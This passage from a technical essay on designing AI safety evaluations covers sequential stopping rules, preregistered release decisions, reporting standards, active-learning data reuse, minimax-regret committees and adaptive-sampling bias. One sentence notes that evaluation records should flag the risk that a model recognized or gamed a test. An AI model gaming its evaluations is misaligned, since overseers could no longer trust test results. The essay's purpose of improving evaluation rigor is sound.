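so the developer can't expect to win, and at higher failure rates it expects to lose. The chance that its stake ever reaches 20 euros is therefore at most 1 in 20, however often it checks and whenever it stops. It gets there after 73 harmless answers in a row, one more than Wald's test requires.

This guarantee covers only the choice of when to stop testing. The developer can still choose easy prompts, use a lenient judge, or run several tests and report the best one. An outside evaluator can help by writing its own prompts and publishing its own results. But it needs enough access and time, and Apollo's three days with Astra were too few for a firm conclusion. The evaluator also has to finish before the developer commits to a release. A later report can still affect safeguards or lead to a withdrawal, but it can't affect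 the original decision.

### Stating the decision before the test

The developer could also publish the decision each test is for, along with the results that would change it. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, propose something similar for organizations that adopt AI tools. Before choosing any measure, the organization writes a brief that lists the people affected, the decision points (such as whether to go ahead after a pilot) and the evidence each decision needs. In their example, a railway company is considering a tool that ranks job applicants. The company's managers want to know whether the tool saves staff time or creates rework, which they can't learn from a general benchmark score.

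*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) offers a common record for public test results that could link to such a statement. Its reporting framework includes the goals of an evaluation, preregistration, the protocol before the run, and any risk that a model recognized or gamed the test. The online cards cover less, because they draw mainly on what developers and testers have already published. Commitments made before a test belong in a separate preregistration that a card can link to.

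Their survey of 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks shows the need for better records. Of the reported results, 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold about half the time. A reader who sees only a final score often can't check it, let alone tell whether the developer had planned to act on it.

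For the test of 1 percent against 5 percent, a useful statement would cover at least these points:

- The choice is between releasing this version and holding it back.
- The prompts come from a named source, and a named judge decides which answers are harmful.
- The model passes if the ratio falls to 1/19 and fails if it reaches 19.
- If neither happens within 400 prompts, the developer holds the model back.
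- The developer will report every run, including runs on earlier versions.

Regulators face the related problem of how much testing to demand. The EU AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks since August 2025, and EU law requires that such demands be proportionate. Mougan and colleagues divide this into three questions:

1. Is the evaluation informative enough? It should be realistic, sensitive to differences between models, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous.
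2. Could another evaluation be at least as informative with less burden? The burden includes money, computing and staff time, and also intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of a model.
3. Is the information worth the burden, given how risky the model seems and how large the developer is?

They recommend starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones only if the results are unclear or suggest a higher risk. To test whether a model can find software flaws, a regulator could begin with HonestCyberEval. If the model does well, the regulator could move on to BountyBench, which is closer to how security experts work, and then to CyberGym, which covers more flaws but appears to cost the most. Suppose the first test costs 1 and a full evaluation costs 50. With the pass rates for the easy test above, about 32 percent of models would fail and need no further testing, so the average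 cost would be about 35 instead of 50.

Mougan and colleagues say that measuring an evaluation's informational value and weighing it against its burden is still an open problem, and that no single metric is enough to compare evaluations. The value of information could be one of the metrics, but only once the regulator has specified the decision and the losses. Those losses have to include harm to the public, or the regulator might reject a useful test as too burdensome.

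## Data for one decision and data for many

A developer that has named a decision and the losses from each mistake can choose tests by the value of information. The general argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Data cost too much for the developer to collect everything.
2. The developer knows which decision the data will serve.
3. The developer can state how bad each mistake would be.
4. The developer's model of what the data will probably show is good enough to plan with.

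If all four premises hold, the developer should choose the data it expects to improve that decision most. This is almost true by definition, so anyone who objects has to dispute a premise.

The premise about cost fails less often than the others. It usually holds for human experts and long agent tests, but choosing data also takes time. The selection rule in Oh et al., for example, took far longer than random selection without reliably improving the policy. When an AI judge can label pairs cheaply, choosing them at random may be better.

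### When data outlive the decision

Labeled data often stay in use longer than the model that helped to choose them. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) used one text classifier to select the texts it was least sure about, then trained a different kind of classifier on them. On movie reviews, with a fifth of the pool labeled, a recurrent neural network was 67.2 percent accurate when trained on random texts and 65.1 percent accurate when trained on texts selected by a support vector machine. The support vector machine selects texts near its own boundary between positive and negative reviews, and these may be of little use for training a model with a different boundary.

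Across four datasets at that size, classifiers did better with texts they had chosen themselves than with random texts in 10 of 12 cases, but texts chosen by another classifier beat random texts in only 10 of 24. Many of the differences were small. In a second task, finding names in text, data chosen by another model beat random data in all four cases at that size.

Newer models resemble one another more, and their data transfer better. In *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) ran 72 transfers among the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Over the whole labeling run, 40 transfers beat random data, 15 made no clear difference and 17 did worse. With the first 500 of 1,500 labels left out, the counts were 56, 11 and 5. A rule that picked only the most uncertain texts did worse than random in 11 of its 24 transfers, compared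 with 2 of 24 for a rule that also selected for variety. A developer that expects to replace its model should therefore prefer a varied dataset and avoid ending the labeling very early.

Preference data also age when the developer replaces the model, because the old model's answers are not on-policy for the new one. *CroCo* (2026) found that training EuroLLM-9B on preference pairs from its own answers beat the baseline in 10 of 14 settings. With pairs from another model's answers, the gain was at most 1.7 points and often close to zero. But *InCo-DPO* (2025) found that a lightly trained Mistral model improved more with answers from a much stronger model than with its own. Models that had already been thoroughly instruction-trained did better with their own answers. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found little difference between the two sources and got the best results from a balanced mixture. Old preference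 data are therefore usually worth keeping, but not relying on alone.

Data can also be reused with a different training method. The DeltaQwen pairs, which had produced a weak reward model, also did much worse with IPO and SimPO than with DPO. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since every pair came from the same two models. Their own rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, drew on all 30 models and did well in all these uses, so data chosen for one purpose can still work for others.

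### Preparing for any later reward

Information Directed Reward Learning picks questions for a single environment, and its answers may be of little use in another. The opposite approach is to collect data that would serve any goal. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what this costs. Their agent explores an environment without seeing any rewards. Afterwards someone gives it a reward function, possibly one designed to be as awkward as possible, and the agent must find a nearly optimal policy without collecting more data. It works as follows:

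1. For each state, learn policies that reach it as often as possible.
2. Run a random mixture of these policies and record what happens.
3. Estimate the probability of moving from each state to every other.
4. When a reward arrives, compute a policy from these estimates.

The agent can ignore states that no policy reaches more than very rarely, because they hardly affect the value of any policy.

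With $S$ states, $A$ actions and a permitted loss of $\epsilon$, the amount of exploration grows as

$$\frac{S^2A}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{for any later reward}, \qquad \frac{SA}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{for one known reward},$$

leaving out the length of each episode and logarithms. With 50 states, preparing for everything can take about 50 times as much data. For one known reward, the agent needs to know only how good the next state will be on average after each action. For every possible reward, it needs the probability of each next state.

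A developer that can't name its decision can often list the likely ones, and preparing for a list takes much less data than preparing for every possible decision. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a result for $N$ candidate rewards in which the amount of data grows with $\log N$, so going from a thousand candidates to a million only doubles that factor. The extra data needed when the reward isn't known in advance also depends on the environment. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) reports that none is needed in linear Markov decision processes, where known features determine the transitions and rewards. These results concern exploration and don't translate directly into numbers of safety tests, but they suggest that a developer should write down its likely later decisions before it collects data to serve all conceivable ones.

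### When people disagree about harms

In the release example, the developer was 80 percent sure its model was good. It would gain 10 from releasing a good model and lose 20 from releasing a bad one. Suppose some members of the release committee think the loss would be 100.

| | Loss of 20 | Loss of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in "good" needed to release | 67% | 91% |
| Choice without tests | Release | Hold back |
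| Value of 20 prompts | 1.11 | 0 |
| Value of 60 prompts | 2.26 | 3.46 |

Twenty harmless answers raise the belief only to 90 percent, just too little for the members who fear the larger loss. Sixty raise it to 98 percent, which is enough for everyone. If two or more of the 60 answers were harmful, everyone would hold the model back. The members would disagree only if one answer were harmful, which has a 29 percent chance, compared with a 73 percent chance of disagreement with 20 prompts. A developer can therefore choose a test that suits a range of stakes, and a longer test may settle the argument without anyone changing their mind about the harm.

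If they still disagree, they can use the minimax-regret rule and choose the action whose largest regret, across all the stakes under consideration, is smallest. Before any tests, the largest regret is 12 for releasing the model, if the loss is 100, and 4 for holding it back, if the loss is 20, so they would hold it back. After one harmful answer in 60, these regrets are 0.87 and 7.04, so they would release it.

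For a choice like this one, minimax regret amounts to using the midpoint of the range, a loss of 60, however many people hold each view. The committee could instead weight the views. If nine members in ten believe the loss is 20 and the rest believe it is 100, the average is 28, and the committee would release the model at 80 percent belief. Under minimax regret, it would hold the model back at that level. Weighting limits the influence of extreme figures, but the committee has to agree on the weights. Minimax regret avoids that argument, but it gives great power to whoever names the most extreme figure. If one member said 1,000 instead of 100, the belief needed for release under minimax regret would rise from 86 to 98 percent.

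Outsiders may also have different stakes. They can weigh a published failure rate with a margin of error against those stakes, but they can hardly do so with a result reported only as "pass". This is a good reason to spend part of the budget on estimation.

### When the plan rests on a wrong model

In the choice between models A and B, further weapons tests had no value only because the developer trusted the shared filter. If an update had broken the filter for B, a developer following the selection rule would never run the tests that could reveal this, and more self-harm tests would only make the developer more confident. The developer's mistaken assumption about the filter would then determine which data are collected, a problem that the theorems on estimate-then-optimize don't cover.

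A small random audit can expose such a mistake. The developer sends 50 randomly chosen weapons requests to both models. If the filter alone decides the outcome, both models should fail on the same requests. If A fails on 10 percent and B on 20, the two models must differ on at least 10 percent of requests, so the chance of seeing no difference in 50 is at most 0.5 percent.

A mixed design makes the audit part of the selection rule. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, suggest picking an item at random with some small probability and following the rule the rest of the time. Every item then has a chance of selection, including those that the developer's model rates as useless. Lowell and colleagues point out that random data are also the only way to find out whether the rule beats random selection. They see this as a practical obstacle, because collecting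 a large random sample would take up the effort that the rule was meant to save. However, even a small random sample can show that the rule is badly wrong.

### Why adaptive averages come out too low

Adaptive testing can bias even a simple average. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, give a small example with two options. Suppose A and B each pass a test half the time. The developer tests each once and gives a third test to whichever did better, or to A if they tie. The last two columns give each option's average score after the third test, in expectation:

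| First results | Third test goes to | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | A | 0.75 | 1 |
| A passes, B fails | A | 0.75 | 0 |
| A fails, B passes | B | 0 | 0.75 |
| Both fail | A | 0.25 | 0 |
| Mean of the four cases | | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

Both averages are 0.0625 too low. If an option's early results are luckily high, further tests bring its average back toward the true value, but if they are unluckily low, the developer tends to stop testing it and the average stays low. Nie and colleagues prove that every option's average is too low, or at best unbiased, under two conditions. A higher average must never make the developer less likely to test an option again, and when the developer doesn't pick an option, that option's results must not affect which of the others the developer picks. Many common bandit methods meet both conditions.

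This is compatible with the optimizer's curse, which concerns only the option with the highest estimate. In the example, the expected value of the higher of the two averages is 0.69, although both true rates are 0.5.

A red team that keeps testing whichever category has failed most often so far will, on average, underestimate every category's failure rate. Nie and colleagues' simplest remedy is to hold out a sample for each option (here, each category), with a size that doesn't depend on the results.

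### What weighting corrects and what it costs

Weighting is the other remedy, and it requires some randomness. Suppose the third test goes to the leader with probability 0.9 and to the other option with probability 0.1. The developer can then estimate A's pass rate as

$$\tfrac12\left(X_1 + \frac{X_3}{\pi}\right)$$

where $X_1$ is A's first result, $\pi$ is the probability that A would get the third test, and $X_3$ is the result of that test, or zero if B got it. This estimate is right on average. But if A fails first, B passes, and A then gets the third test and passes it, the estimate is 5, for a rate that can't exceed 1. Weighting removes a bias of 0.05 and raises the standard deviation from 0.40 to 0.65. With so few tests, the biased average is closer to the truth.

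Farquhar and colleagues deal with a related bias. When a rule chooses which items to label from a pool, the labeled items no longer represent the pool. If the pool has $N$ items, the developer labels $M$ of them, and the rule picked the $m$-th with probability $q_m$, that item gets the weight

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right)$$

Under random selection, every weight is 1. In a pool much larger than the number of labels, an item that was ten times as likely to be picked as under random selection gets a weight of about 0.1. If the rule could never have picked some items, weighting cannot remove the bias caused by their absence.

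The effect on variance depends on the rule for choosing tests. Suppose 10 percent of requests look risky, and the model fails on 10 percent of these and 1 percent of the rest, for a true overall failure rate of 1.9 percent. With 1,000 random tests, the standard error is 0.43 percentage points. If a quarter of the tests go to risky requests, the raw failure rate is about 3.3 percent, but the weighted estimate is correct on average and its standard error falls to 0.38 points. If nine tenths go to risky requests, the standard error rises to 0.90 points, because each of the few ordinary tests counts nine times.

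Farquhar and colleagues conclude that weighting usually helps when estimating a finished model's error rate, and has little downside. When used in training, weighting improved linear regression but made neural networks slightly worse or left them unchanged. They attribute the neural network result to two errors that partly cancel, since overfitting makes a network look too good on its training data and selecting hard items makes it look too bad.

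The selection rule doesn't matter to a Bayesian developer who updates beliefs correctly and whose model of the data is right. A random audit is meant to check whether that model is right.

### Regret during testing and accurate estimates

When tests involve real users, the developer also pays for every user who gets the worse option. Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, prove a limit on how well any experiment can both serve its users and estimate the difference between two options. If $e_\nu(n)$ is the expected error of that estimate after $n$ users and $R_\nu(n)$ is the cumulative regret, then for some constant $c$

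$$\max_\nu\; e_\nu(n)\sqrt{R_\nu(n)} \;\ge\; c$$

where the maximum is over the possible pairs of options. A rough calculation shows why. If the gap is $\Delta$ and $m$ users get the worse option, the regret is $\Delta m$ and the error is about $1/\sqrt m$. The error times the square root of the regret is then $\sqrt\Delta$, whatever the value of $m$. With a gap of 0.1, giving 100 users the worse option loses 10 and leaves an error of about 0.1. To halve the error, the developer has to give it to 400 users and lose 40.

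The developer can choose how much accuracy to give up for lower regret. In Simchi-Levi and Wang's design, once the worse option is clear, user number $t$ still gets it with probability proportional to $1/t^\alpha$. At $\alpha=0$, a fixed share of users keeps getting it, which gives the most accurate estimate and the most regret. At $\alpha=1$, regret grows only logarithmically, but the guarantee on the error no longer improves with more users. In their simulations with two options, the average estimate stayed close to the truth at every setting, but individual estimates varied more as $\alpha$ rose.

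More detailed feedback can ease the trade-off. *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (Xie, Cao and Xu, 2026) studies experiments that combine several changes at once. Seeing the result of each change instead of only the total made estimates more accurate, while regret grew at the same rate.

Adapting to results can also make estimates more accurate. Suppose the results for one option have a standard deviation of 1 and those for another have 3. With 400 tests, an even split gives a total variance of 0.05, while 100 tests of the first and 300 of the second give 0.04. The developer doesn't know the standard deviations in advance, so in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026) start with an equal number of tests of each option and then shift toward the noisier one. They show that this can give more accurate estimates than an equal split, even in experiments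 of modest size, once the first stage is informative enough. They also give simple formulas for combining this sampling with an existing bandit algorithm when regret matters too.

### Splitting a budget of 1,000 tests

In offline tests no user gets the worse option, and the main question is how to divide the budget. Suppose 10 percent of requests to a model are sensitive, and the developer will add a filter for them if the measured failure rate exceeds 4 percent. Only tests on sensitive requests help with this decision. But the developer also thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an unanticipated fault affects 1 percent of ordinary requests.

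The developer divides 1,000 tests between a fixed random sample of all requests and targeted tests on sensitive ones. It plans for the case in which the true failure rate on sensitive requests is 6 percent, so leaving out the filter would be a mistake. Leaving it out loses 100, and so does missing the fault if there is one.

| Random tests | Targeted tests | Chance of wrongly leaving out the filter | Chance of seeing the fault, if it exists | Expected loss |
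|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0% | 10.3 |
| 200 | 800 | 0.5% | 84% | 2.1 |
| 400 | 600 | 1.2% | 97% | 1.5 |
| 700 | 300 | 4.0% | 99.8% | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 28% | almost 100% | 27.7 |

The first 200 random tests hardly affect the filter decision, because 1,000 tests were more than the decision needed and about 20 of the random ones also concern sensitive requests. The next 200 bring a smaller improvement, and beyond that the random sample takes too many tests away from the filter decision. If the developer thought there was only a 1 percent chance that the fault existed, 200 random tests would be better than 400, with an expected loss of about 0.7 instead of 1.3.

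The random sample also lets the developer estimate the overall failure rate, which it can't do with targeted tests alone. If the fault exists, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.7 percentage points with 200 random tests and 0.5 with 400, after weighting sensitive and ordinary requests by their share of use. A developer that expects to reuse the data therefore has a reason to choose the larger sample. It should fix the sample size before testing and keep the results separate, so that it can later check a new model or selection rule against data that no earlier rule has influenced.
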